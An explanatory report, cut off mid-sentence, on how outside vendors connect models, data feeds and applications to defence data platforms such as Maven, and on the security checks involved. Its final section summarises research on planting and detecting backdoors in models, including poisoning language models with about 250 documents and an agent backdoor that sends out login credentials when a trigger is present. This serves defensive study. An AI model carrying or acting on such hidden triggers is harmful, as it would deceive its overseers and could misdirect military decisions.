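# Third-party data integrations in defence AI platforms: supply-chain security and vendor assessment

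## Defence data platforms and what outside vendors add to them

A defence data platform is shared software that gathers military data from many sources and lets users and applications search, analyse and act on it. Armed forces buy such platforms because their sensors, stock records and planning tools developed separately, often with incompatible data formats. Drew Cukor, the retired US Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

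The US Maven Smart System is the best-known of these platforms. The American software company Palantir builds and runs it, which makes Palantir the *platform operator*. Other companies, called *third-party vendors*, connect applications, AI models and data feeds to it. An *integration* is one of these connections, together with the access rights the vendor's product receives. Integrations are much of the appeal of a shared platform, since no single company makes everything a military staff needs, but they also bring in components that neither the military nor the operator built.

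### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users, initially to search surveillance video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. Strictly, "Maven" is the whole programme, which includes separate work on recognising targets automatically. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see and act on the results, though officials often call it simply Maven.

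A defence data platform can support each step from detecting a target to striking it. A drone or satellite sends imagery to the platform, where a computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise objects in pictures, marks a possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen. A human analyst checks the label. If the user decides to pursue the target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects through the same sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said that this sequence once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

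All of this depends on having a wide range of data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Besides drone video and satellite imagery, the platform takes in troop records, logistics data and supply-chain status (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Army teaches soldiers to use it for data "from weather to troop locations" (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

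Maven seems to make targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the 2026 war with Iran. These figures measure output, not how often the detections were right.

Maven is no longer used only for targeting. Stanley has listed logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses, and he said the war with Iran had exposed a need for a better view of the munitions inventory (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By his count, the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

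### Who runs it, and how far it has spread

In October 2026 Marine Corps officials described Maven as a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform that holds data belonging to the Defense Department. Stanley, demonstrating it in March, had called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", a phrase that usually means the supplier keeps the software and the customer pays for access. Both descriptions could be accurate if the government owns the installed system and the data but licenses Palantir's code. It is unclear from either description who owns which part, and this matters to an outside vendor because ownership affects who can grant access and who can inspect what comes in.

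James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An earlier count put the figure above 20,000 in May 2025. Palantir claims that the user base doubles every six months, which is roughly consistent with these counts: at that pace, 20,000 users would become about 50,000 after eight months and about 127,000 after sixteen. None of the counts separates daily users from people who have an account but seldom use it.

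By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations by region or function, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps extended accounts across its organisation from 1 October. The Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, included the platform in its modernisation plan in November, according to Harper's *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's first contract with Palantir for the platform, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years. A year later officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding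 Palantir' memo* (2026).

NATO has its own version of Palantir's Maven. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies bought it in six months without competing bids, one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history. NATO's operations command said the purpose was to share data from "older systems, third-party apps, and even custom solutions", so outside products were planned from the start.

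In the United States, deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials on 9 March 2026 to make Maven a *programme of record* by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), that status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. It would make the platform about as permanent as anything the Pentagon buys. Whether officials met the deadline is unclear. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), published in late November, mentions the directive but does not report that the change was completed, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven. The office in charge has meanwhile changed its name from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super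 Intelligence Office, after a presidential order that agencies write "super intelligence" for AI.

### The layers of a platform

A platform like Maven is easiest to understand as four layers, each resting on the one beneath.

The bottom layer is computing, which consists of the servers, storage and networks on which everything else runs. Maven uses commercial cloud infrastructure and works at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. Secure computing is scarce, and Mazol called this one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, since the department cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre.

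The data layer above it collects information from each source, converts it into a common form and applies the rules on who may see it. The next layer contains the development tools, which staff and companies use to build new functions. Palantir's Maven Logic, for instance, lets people assemble and test functions that use a language model without writing code, and Maven Agent Studio supplies AI assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information. The top layer contains the applications, which show military users maps and target lists.

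A vendor's product can enter at any layer, and how far a fault can spread depends largely on the layer. A badly made map application misleads the people who use it, but a corrupted feed in the data layer reaches every application that reads from it, including those made by companies that have never heard of the feed's supplier.

### Models, data pipelines and dependencies

Vendors bring three things onto a platform, and many products contain all of them.

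A *model* is a program that has learned its behaviour from examples, not from rules written line by line, so nobody can simply read its rules off. One example is Claude, a large language model from the company Anthropic. Palantir connected it to Maven through its own Artificial Intelligence Platform, and Claude supplied the system's language functions until the Pentagon moved to exclude it in 2026. Such models let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The wider Maven programme handles many models. ECS, a contractor that brings partner companies into the programme, claims in its promotional brochure *How AI Innovation Transformed the Battlefield* (2025) that more than 1,500 models have been delivered and more than 2,000 validated.

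A *data pipeline* is the chain of software that collects, converts and delivers data from a source to its users. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which detections from drone sensors flowed into Maven, where an AI agent used them to recommend next steps. Somebody has to write the software that translates the sensor's coordinates and time stamps and passes the result to Maven. If that software mixes up two coordinate systems, an object that the model detected correctly appears in the wrong place on the map.

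A *dependency* is any outside software, model, data or service that a product needs in order to work. For example, a mapping application may rely on a free code library to open satellite image files. Volunteers may maintain that library, and it probably relies on other libraries that the application's vendor did not choose. Likewise, any Maven tool that sent questions to Claude depended on Anthropic, whether or not its users knew.

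An application that warns of suspicious ships might use a model to flag unusual movements, a pipeline to bring in position reports from a commercial supplier, and several dozen code libraries. A buyer who examines only the company named on the contract misses most of what is coming onto the network.

### What can be lost

US federal law defines information security as the protection of three properties. *Confidentiality* means only authorised people can see the information. *Integrity* means nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it. *Availability* means authorised users can reach it when they need it. An integration can compromise any of these, whether through malice or accident.

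On a platform used for targeting, a loss of confidentiality would let an enemy learn what US forces have found and where US units are. It could then move the target or attack first. A loss of integrity may be worse because work continues as normal. A false label or a shifted coordinate could send a weapon to the wrong building, and a wrong fuel figure could push an unsuitable aircraft to the top of the ranking. Human review offers some protection. An analyst who looks at the image can reject a bus labelled as a missile launcher, but is much less likely to notice that a fuel figure from three steps earlier in the process is out of date.

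Availability matters more as a platform succeeds. A cell of 20 people that uses a platform to do the work of 2,000 cannot do that work by hand during an outage, and the older systems it might have fallen back on may no longer exist.

The same losses have different effects in logistics. An enemy with stolen stock records would learn which munitions are running short and roughly how long a campaign can last. If someone inflated the count of missiles at a depot, commanders would plan operations around weapons that are not there, and might find out only when the crates arrived. An outage of a few hours would be ruinous during a strike but may only delay a shipment, though after a week units start to run out of supplies.

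### Terms for the checks

*Onboarding* covers the contractual, technical and security steps for adding a vendor's product to a platform. The Pentagon's documented route for this is called Open DAGIR.

An *authorization to operate* is a US official's formal acceptance of a system's remaining security risk, so an authorized system may still have flaws. A system needs this authorization before it runs on a military network. The *authorizing official* grants or refuses it and answers for the risk. Feinberg's March order moved that role for Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

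A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a common library, an operator with good SBOMs can search them to find the affected products quickly. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) extends the list to models, training data and their lineage. Both support *provenance*, the record of where data, code or a model came from and who changed it.

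*Supply chain risk* generally means the danger that a supplier or its product harms the system that relies on it. US statutes define it more narrowly, as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system through what the military buys.

### The evidence available

No public experiment has tested a fielded defence data platform against these dangers. The most obvious reason is secrecy. Maven runs largely on classified networks, which outside researchers cannot enter, and the Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about its move to a programme of record, citing operational security. Published results would also give attackers a list of weaknesses, and a realistic attack on a system in daily use could disrupt the operations it supports. Feinberg wrote that programme status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but that testing may well happen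 out of public view. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at a 2025 interoperability exercise, but an official told Rozouvan that, for technical reasons, the alliance would not officially test it there alongside other systems. A former senior US defence official, speaking anonymously, suspected "a lot of flaws" on the security side because of the hasty transition, but did not describe any particular flaw.

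The remaining evidence is indirect and varies in strength. Official documents set out what the military requires of a vendor, though practice may differ. Mathematical theory can show that a hidden fault is possible, or that a given kind of test would miss it. Researchers have planted such faults in models and tried to find them again, but under laboratory conditions they chose themselves. Scans and audits of software and models count weaknesses in components a vendor might use, but do not show which of them a military platform contains. Outside data feeds have failed publicly, so anyone could record the errors. The two documented cases closest to the subject are the Army's security review of its NGC2 command-and-control system and the exclusion of Claude. However, the Army was reviewing a prototype, and the dispute over Claude arose from contract terms rather than a discovered fault in the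 model.

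## The documented route by which a vendor joins a platform

The Pentagon's documented route onto Maven is Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories), which the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) launched in May 2024. It is a framework of rules and contracts for buying software from many companies and connecting it to government-owned data. In the Department of Defense's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities*, the office promised that companies would keep their intellectual property and the government its data.

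### Three layers and the interfaces between them

The main aim was to avoid dependence on one vendor. In older programmes, a lead contractor often built a whole system with technology that was incompatible with other companies' products, so changing one part could mean rebuilding the rest. According to Breaking Defense's *Open DAGIR*, a senior defence official described the alternative to reporters as three layers. The bottom layer is the data infrastructure, which Palantir builds and runs while the government still owns and controls the data. The middle layer consists of mature applications that the Pentagon licenses for whole organisations, of which the official named only the Maven Smart System. The top layer is a "competitive environment" where military commands post new needs and companies compete to meet them.

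Defense Daily's account of the briefing says the government owns the data, the infrastructure that holds it and the related processing, but pays a licence fee for the Maven application that runs on top. This division may explain why officials have called Maven both government-owned and a Palantir product.

Products from different companies can work together only if the layers have open interfaces, meaning published rules for how one program asks another for data or returns a result. With such rules a command can replace a map application without rebuilding the database beneath it. The products also have to share some basic services:

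- A data catalogue lists what data exists and what each field means.
- An authorization service decides, request by request, whether a user or program may see a piece of data. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the authorization to operate.
- An API gateway receives requests from applications and turns away those without valid credentials. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs.
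- Logging records who asked for what, so that investigators can trace a leak or a false entry.

Palantir's technical documentation describes comparable functions. Its platform takes users' identities from the customer's existing login system. Administrators can grant permissions by role, classification level or the purpose for which someone needs the data, and can retrieve the security records through an API.

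It is debatable how much independence this gives the Pentagon. Breaking Defense pointed out that the Pentagon could in theory replace Palantir too. However, every application written for Maven sends its requests in the format that Palantir's interface requires, so a successor would have to imitate that interface or each vendor would have to rewrite its product. There was also little competition for the bottom layer. The Pentagon received a single bid for the $480 million Maven contract, according to its contract notice, which EnvZone's *Palantir’s Maven Smart System* reproduces.

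### From requirement to long-term contract

A product passes through four steps. First, a military command states a requirement. Second, companies compete, and the winner runs a pilot, usually under an *other transaction agreement*, a type of contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The third step is evaluation, which the CDAO planned to carry out through its Global Information Dominance Experiments, a quarterly series in which military staff try out new software. In the final step, transition, a successful product moves to a long-term contract, while the Pentagon retires one that met only a temporary need.

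The first Open DAGIR challenge followed this pattern. In August 2024 the Pentagon asked for products that would help supply forces under attack. Companies had until 6 September to upload a five-minute pitch video to the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online catalogue for government buyers, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Chief Digital, AI Office Launches Open DAGIR Challenge on Tradewinds*. DEFCON AI, which makes planning software, later announced that the CDAO had rated its ARTIV tool "awardable" in this challenge. An awardable product has passed a competitive assessment, so an office may buy it without another competition. The rating does not mean that anyone has bought the product, inspected its code or connected it to Maven.

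A vendor's product needs an interim authority to test before a pilot on a military network, and an authorization to operate before regular use. The cybersecurity risk assessment therefore falls at two points, between selection and pilot and again between evaluation and operational use. This timing is inferred from the required permissions, because neither the launch announcement nor the official's briefing assigns the assessment to a particular step. If a command needs a tool urgently, the second point may come long before any long-term contract.

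These permissions now seem to take up most of the time. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that marketplaces and other transaction agreements had cut vendor selection "from months to single-digit days", but that the full process, from a public call for proposals to an authorization to operate, "could be 18 months". He described both permissions as bottlenecks and said his office was testing AI to speed up approvals, Croxton reports. Faster approval would especially help small vendors, since few can wait that long for revenue. It would also put pressure on the one stage where someone must accept the security risk in writing.

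Radha Plumb, who headed the CDAO in 2024, wanted the experiments that precede full authorization to give industry "front-row access to both our data and our users". If a pilot uses real operational data, the interim permission is the only formal security decision that protects that data.

### The awards to Palantir and Anduril

The Pentagon made two awards to Palantir when it launched Open DAGIR. One was a $480 million contract that paid for access to Maven and its underlying infrastructure. The other was a $33 million prototype agreement to bring products from other vendors and the government onto the platform. Palantir won the agreement in 30 days through Tradewinds, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's AI office awards Palantir a contract to create a data-sharing ecosystem* (2024).

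Under the second award, Palantir receives money to help possible competitors join a platform that it runs and sells applications on. It has a reason to help them, because a platform with more applications is worth more to the customer. But if an outside product competed with one of Palantir's own tools, the company would also have a reason to delay that product. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

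In December 2024 the CDAO extended Open DAGIR to frontline units by awarding Anduril, an American defence technology company, a three-year, $100 million agreement for Edge Data Integration Services. The award followed three years of work on a prototype. The CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and AI Office Announces Award of Edge Data Integration* (2024) describes a "tactical data mesh" that lets units exchange data quickly across different networks. The Pentagon committed $33 million immediately, according to Inside Defense's *CDAO awards Anduril $100M to scale Lattice-powered Edge Data Mesh*. That $33 million is unrelated to Palantir's onboarding agreement, which was for the same amount.

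Anduril's mesh, which runs on its Lattice software, translates data from more than a hundred types of sensor so that a unit can subscribe to the feeds it needs without going through a headquarters. Anduril also released a software development kit, a set of tools that other companies can use to write translators and applications. Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data* (2024) quotes Thomas Keane, a senior vice-president at Anduril, as saying the aim was to "remove Anduril as any form of bottleneck". The first ten partners included the start-ups Apex and Saronic and the much larger Oracle and Textron.

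On Maven, the operator helps bring each product onto the platform, while on Lattice a company can build and publish without asking the operator. Keane was speaking only of Anduril's permission, so a product on a military network would still need the government's. But under the open arrangement, one fewer party has examined the product. That matters because the mesh can integrate weapons as well as sensors, and partners can act on its data with their own generative AI, according to an Anduril statement carried by Joint Forces News.

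### What became of the framework in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the CDAO reported that it had "established clear onboarding pathways" onto Maven, along with an easier development environment for companies that wanted to try out applications. In the same report (CDAO, 2025), it promised an app store for Anduril's mesh and draft measures of how well the framework was working.

The CDAO next planned to open Advana, the Pentagon's data platform for business and financial analysis, to many vendors through a ten-year contract worth up to $15 billion. By July 2025 it had cancelled the draft solicitation and put the programme on hold, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon halts $15B Advana recompete draft solicitation* (2025). Many senior staff had left the CDAO by then. In January 2026 the Pentagon restructured Advana as the War Data Platform, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

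The framework's marketplace and technical pipeline have survived, whether or not officials still call them Open DAGIR. CDAO's official page, *OPEN DAGIR*, was still online in December 2025 and carried the department's new name. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes money to maintain a pipeline through which third-party vendors can develop and field applications. In September 2026, Stanley was still advising vendors to use the Tradewinds marketplace.

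The Pentagon does not seem to have announced the completion of the $33 million agreement, a successor to it, or a list of the products brought onto Maven under it. GovCon Wire reports that the deputy secretary's March 2026 order made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir, so the Army would probably award any successor.

Demand for outside products has continued. In August 2025 a Navy admiral encouraged small companies to build tools that make Maven's data easier to use, according to GovCon Wire's *Navy Seeks Small Companies for Maven Smart System Data Accessibility Effort* (2025). In May 2026 Palantir counted more than 20,000 active developer accounts on its systems across the department, including the Army's and Air Force's platforms as well as Maven. Many of these accounts may belong to military staff.

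NATO has disclosed more about its own version of Maven, which is outside Open DAGIR. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the alliance's Maven task force, said in a mid-2026 speech that it had integrated 15 systems in less than a year, with suppliers including companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom. He added that ten more prototypes, picked from 425 applications, were about to follow. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) dates the final selection to the day before his speech, so the prototypes were presumably early versions. One company that has named itself is Picogrid, an American firm that connects field sensors to command systems. *Picogrid Selected to Support Maven Across NATO* (Slosarik, 2026) announced that NATO had chosen the firm for a challenge to link such sensors to Maven.

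### The technical forms of an integration

The vendor delivers a *containerised application* as a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, and the platform's own computers run it. Because the image is self-contained, it runs in much the same way on any suitable server, including one inside a classified network.

An *API client* is an application that runs outside the platform and sends requests to it. According to Palantir's developer documentation, a developer registers the application, selects the kinds of record it needs and receives code for requesting them. The application presents a token, a digital pass that covers only those kinds of record. The platform also applies the permissions of the person using the application, so the application gets only what both allow. For example, if the token covers stock levels and unit locations but the user is allowed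 to see only stock levels, the application receives only those.

This is a sensible design, but the token's access is only as narrow as the developer's selection. Palantir also groups similar records so that programmers don't have to name each type. For example, an application that requests "organizations" also receives military units, because the platform classifies a unit as a kind of organization. A reviewer who reads only the application's code could therefore underestimate how much data it retrieves.

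A *data connector* moves data between an outside source and the platform. Palantir supplies more than 210 ready-made connectors and says its platform can take in almost any type of file. Some connectors carry another system's conclusions, such as the drone detections in Palantir's March 2026 example, instead of raw measurements.

A *hosted model* runs on the platform's own computers. The vendor hands over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and the platform runs the model without contacting the vendor. With an *outside model service*, the provider keeps the weights and an application sends each question to the provider's servers. On classified networks, those servers must be inside an approved environment, which severely limits the choice of models. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said connecting a model to such networks takes "a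 lot of work" and that he could not simply switch on several others.

The table shows the access that each form usually has. A careful configuration can narrow it.

| Form | What it can read | What it can write | How it can change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containerised application | Data the platform gives it, and anything else its account and network connections can reach | Its own storage, and platform records if its account allows | The vendor supplies a new image and the operator installs it |
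| API client | Records that both its token and the user's permissions cover | Records that both allow it to edit | The vendor can change the program on its own servers |
| Data connector | The outside source, or the platform data selected for export | The datasets that receive the feed | Every delivery brings new data, even if the code stays the same |
| Hosted model | Whatever an application puts in its input | Its answer, plus any action an application lets it take | The operator installs new weights or trains the model further |
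| Outside model service | Every question, with any attached documents | Its answer, plus any action an application lets it take | The provider can change the model on its own servers |

The last column is the hardest for an authorizing official to control. Anyone can compare today's copy of a container image with the approved one because it is a fixed file, but an API client on the vendor's servers can't be checked this way. Its token limits which records leave the platform, but not what the vendor does with them afterwards. A hosted model may also change. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promotes open models on Palantir's platform partly because agencies can keep improving them with new data and feedback. After several rounds of these improvements, the model in use is no longer the one that evaluators tested.

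### An invented example: the spare-parts forecaster

In this invented example, a small firm offers the US Army a tool that predicts shortages of truck parts. The tool consists of a container image, a language model and a daily shipping feed. The model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its weights, and the firm has *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on mechanics' repair notes. The model reads a note such as "coolant leak, truck waited nine days for pump" and picks out the part. The forecasting program in the container combines these results with stock levels and the arrival dates of cargo ships. Numbers in brackets mark each point where someone relies on another party's check.

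The firm starts with a pitch video, and the contracting officer trusts that the marketplace's assessors judged it properly (1). The firm's engineers build the container image from a free operating system and about eighty free code libraries. They have no time to read all that code, so they trust that the volunteers who maintain it reviewed each change (2). When the image reaches the platform's pipeline, a scanner checks the libraries against a list of known flaws, and the operator relies on whoever compiles the list (3).

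The authorizing official does not inspect the servers that will run the container. Palantir already has an authorization for them, so the official relies on those who granted it (4). This part of the example is close to real practice. In February 2026, Palantir announced that its cloud authorization, which covers sensitive unclassified and secret data, now extended to customers' own servers and equipment in the field. Its FedStart programme lets other software companies run their products inside Palantir's already approved environment.

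Next the firm registers the application and selects the types of record it needs. Palantir's documentation lists "Materiel Status Event" and "Materiel Requirement" among the available types, and the firm requests permission to read the first and write the second. The person who approves the registration relies on the firm to have correctly identified what the program needs (5). Each time a soldier opens the forecaster, the platform relies on the Army's login system to have confirmed the soldier's identity (6).

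The firm took its language model from a public website. It trusts that the original developer checked the training data (7) and that the website made sure the file is the one the developer uploaded (8). During the pilot, Army evaluators give the model 500 repair notes, and it identifies the right part in 470 of them. This tests the model's ordinary performance, but the evaluators rely on the firm's own records for the origin of the model and of the notes used in fine-tuning (9). The scanner that examined the code libraries is little help here, because it checks software for known flaws and the model's weights are a very large file of numbers.

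The shipping feed comes from a commercial supplier, which gathers reports from ships and ports and relies on them to give correct positions and dates (10). The firm's connector checks that each date is in the correct format, but the firm relies on the supplier to have checked that the date is true (11). If the forecaster runs on a secret network, the file also has to pass through a guarded transfer point, where software can block malicious code but cannot check whether a ship is really late. Once the feed is on the platform, another company's port-planning tool also starts using it. That company relies on the forecaster's firm to have vetted the supplier (12), although it has no contract with that firm.

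The forecaster adds a request for 40 water pumps to the platform. The supply officer who approves it has no practical way to repeat the calculation and relies on the evaluators' finding that the forecasts are usually right (13). Eight months later the firm sends a new image and describes it as a minor update. An authorizing official who accepts that description is relying on the firm to know everything that changed (14), including in the eighty libraries it did not write.

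In this example, the military and the operator themselves test only whether the product's libraries have known flaws and whether it performs well on a sample of repair notes. For everything else, they rely on paperwork, reputation or somebody else's approval. A real review might be stricter, and some of this reliance is unavoidable because no official could examine every library and every ship's report. The weakness is that the checks cover different things and nobody sees all of them; the supply officer, for example, has probably never heard of the shipping supplier.

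### From the documents to actual practice

Announcements, contracts and manuals are good evidence of how the Pentagon and the operators intended onboarding to work and of what the software allows, but poor evidence of what happens in practice. Companies wrote many of them to attract customers, so their descriptions of speed and openness are best read as aims. The Pentagon has not published how many products vendors have applied to add to Maven, how many an authorizing official has refused, or how often anyone examines an update. Palantir's documentation establishes that a developer can limit an application to two kinds of record, but only the platform's registration records, which are not public, would show whether developers on Maven usually do so.

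## Theory and laboratory tests of tampered models

In the spare-parts example, the Army's evaluators tested the language model on 500 repair notes and took the firm's word for where the model came from. A buyer with more money could test it on 50,000 notes or study its weights. Whether either method would reveal tampering depends mostly on who did it and how much of the model the buyer can see.

The usual worry is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular *trigger* is present in the input. The trigger might be a phrase in a document or a coloured patch on the roof of a truck. Without it the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will probably miss the fault. Even if a trigger appeared by chance in one of every 10,000 repair notes, a random sample of 500 would contain it only about 5 per cent of the time, and an attacker would choose a far rarer one.

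An outsider can plant a backdoor by *poisoning*, which means corrupting the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An honest developer may never find out. Whoever runs the training can also alter the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers that training starts from.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The best-known theoretical result concerns a dishonest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get a loan application approved by changing a few insignificant details.

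Their definition compares two ways of producing a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Honest training returns only the classifier, while the dishonest procedure also returns a key. With the key, an attacker can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that the classifier puts in the other category. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

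The first theorem covers a buyer who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. It applies to every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If it holds, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original disagree. Reading the weights would not help the buyer find such an input either, though it might well reveal that something had been added to the model.

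In the second theorem, the buyer can see everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't detect the backdoor. This is a much stronger claim, but the proof covers only two simple families of network, each with a single hidden layer of artificial neurons. The developer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof shows that any efficient way to detect the backdoor would also solve problems assumed to be too hard for any efficient algorithm. For one family, these are certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the other family, the problem is to pick out a certain faint pattern hidden in random data.

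The second theorem covers only networks simpler than any modern target-recognition model, so it does not establish that a buyer's model could hide a backdoor this well. If its assumptions hold, it does rule out an efficient detector that works on every model. A buyer who sees only outputs is worse off, because the first theorem is not limited to simple networks.

Goldwasser and colleagues also looked at whether a buyer could remove a backdoor by training the model further. They proved that a developer can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers as before but the standard training method cannot change it. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would at least notice that the training had no effect. They left open whether the backdoors in the second theorem can be made to survive further training.

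A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor that they can't find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x + u* and *y − u*, and then asks it to add the two results. The *u* cancels out. Each attempt takes three calls and goes wrong less than half the time, so if the user repeats it with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* gains nothing, because the user never asks about that *x* directly.

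This method works without access to the weights, but only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial formula, and some yes-or-no tasks that depend on only a few features or a short series of decisions. A forecast of fuel use might roughly fit one of these patterns. Nobody has such a formula for whether a picture contains a missile launcher, so the method is of little use for the models that matter most in targeting.

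Defenders are in a better position when the attacker is an outsider who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot get the protection described in the 2022 theorems. If a model can learn the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger from examples labelled according to that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no version of the attack both worked and kept its rule hidden.

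However, Kaneko assumes the defender has the model's weights and examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. A buyer with no reason for suspicion would not have those examples. Kaneko expects them to come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigating an incident, but on a targeting platform, waiting for an incident could be too late.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

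In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the largest poisoning experiments of their kind. Researchers had usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1 per cent of a huge collection is more text than most attackers could plant. To test this, the team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were the only part the attacker controlled.

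The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A developer therefore can't make the poisoned documents ineffective by collecting more data, and a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert them.

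The behaviour they planted was very limited. The model produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, but it is probably among the easier things to teach a model, and a user would notice it at once. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

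In one of the same paper's smaller experiments, a trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. In another, the team poisoned the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B so that it would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned only on clean data, so neither kind of test would have revealed the tampering.

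*SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to *agents*, models that can use other software. The hidden behaviour was an extra action that sent out login credentials when the system date was in 2026. Success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make the tampering much easier to detect.

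The fine-tuning results probably matter most for a small defence vendor. A firm that fine-tunes on mechanics' notes gathers them from many people and is unlikely to read them all. Nobody has tested how many bad notes it would take to make a model name the wrong part.

### TrojAI and models that read images

The most thorough tests of whether a buyer can detect tampering come from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme started in 2020, and its results were published in January 2026 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor. TrojAI assumed that the buyer receives a finished model from somebody else and can see little or none of its training data, much like the military on a shared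 platform.

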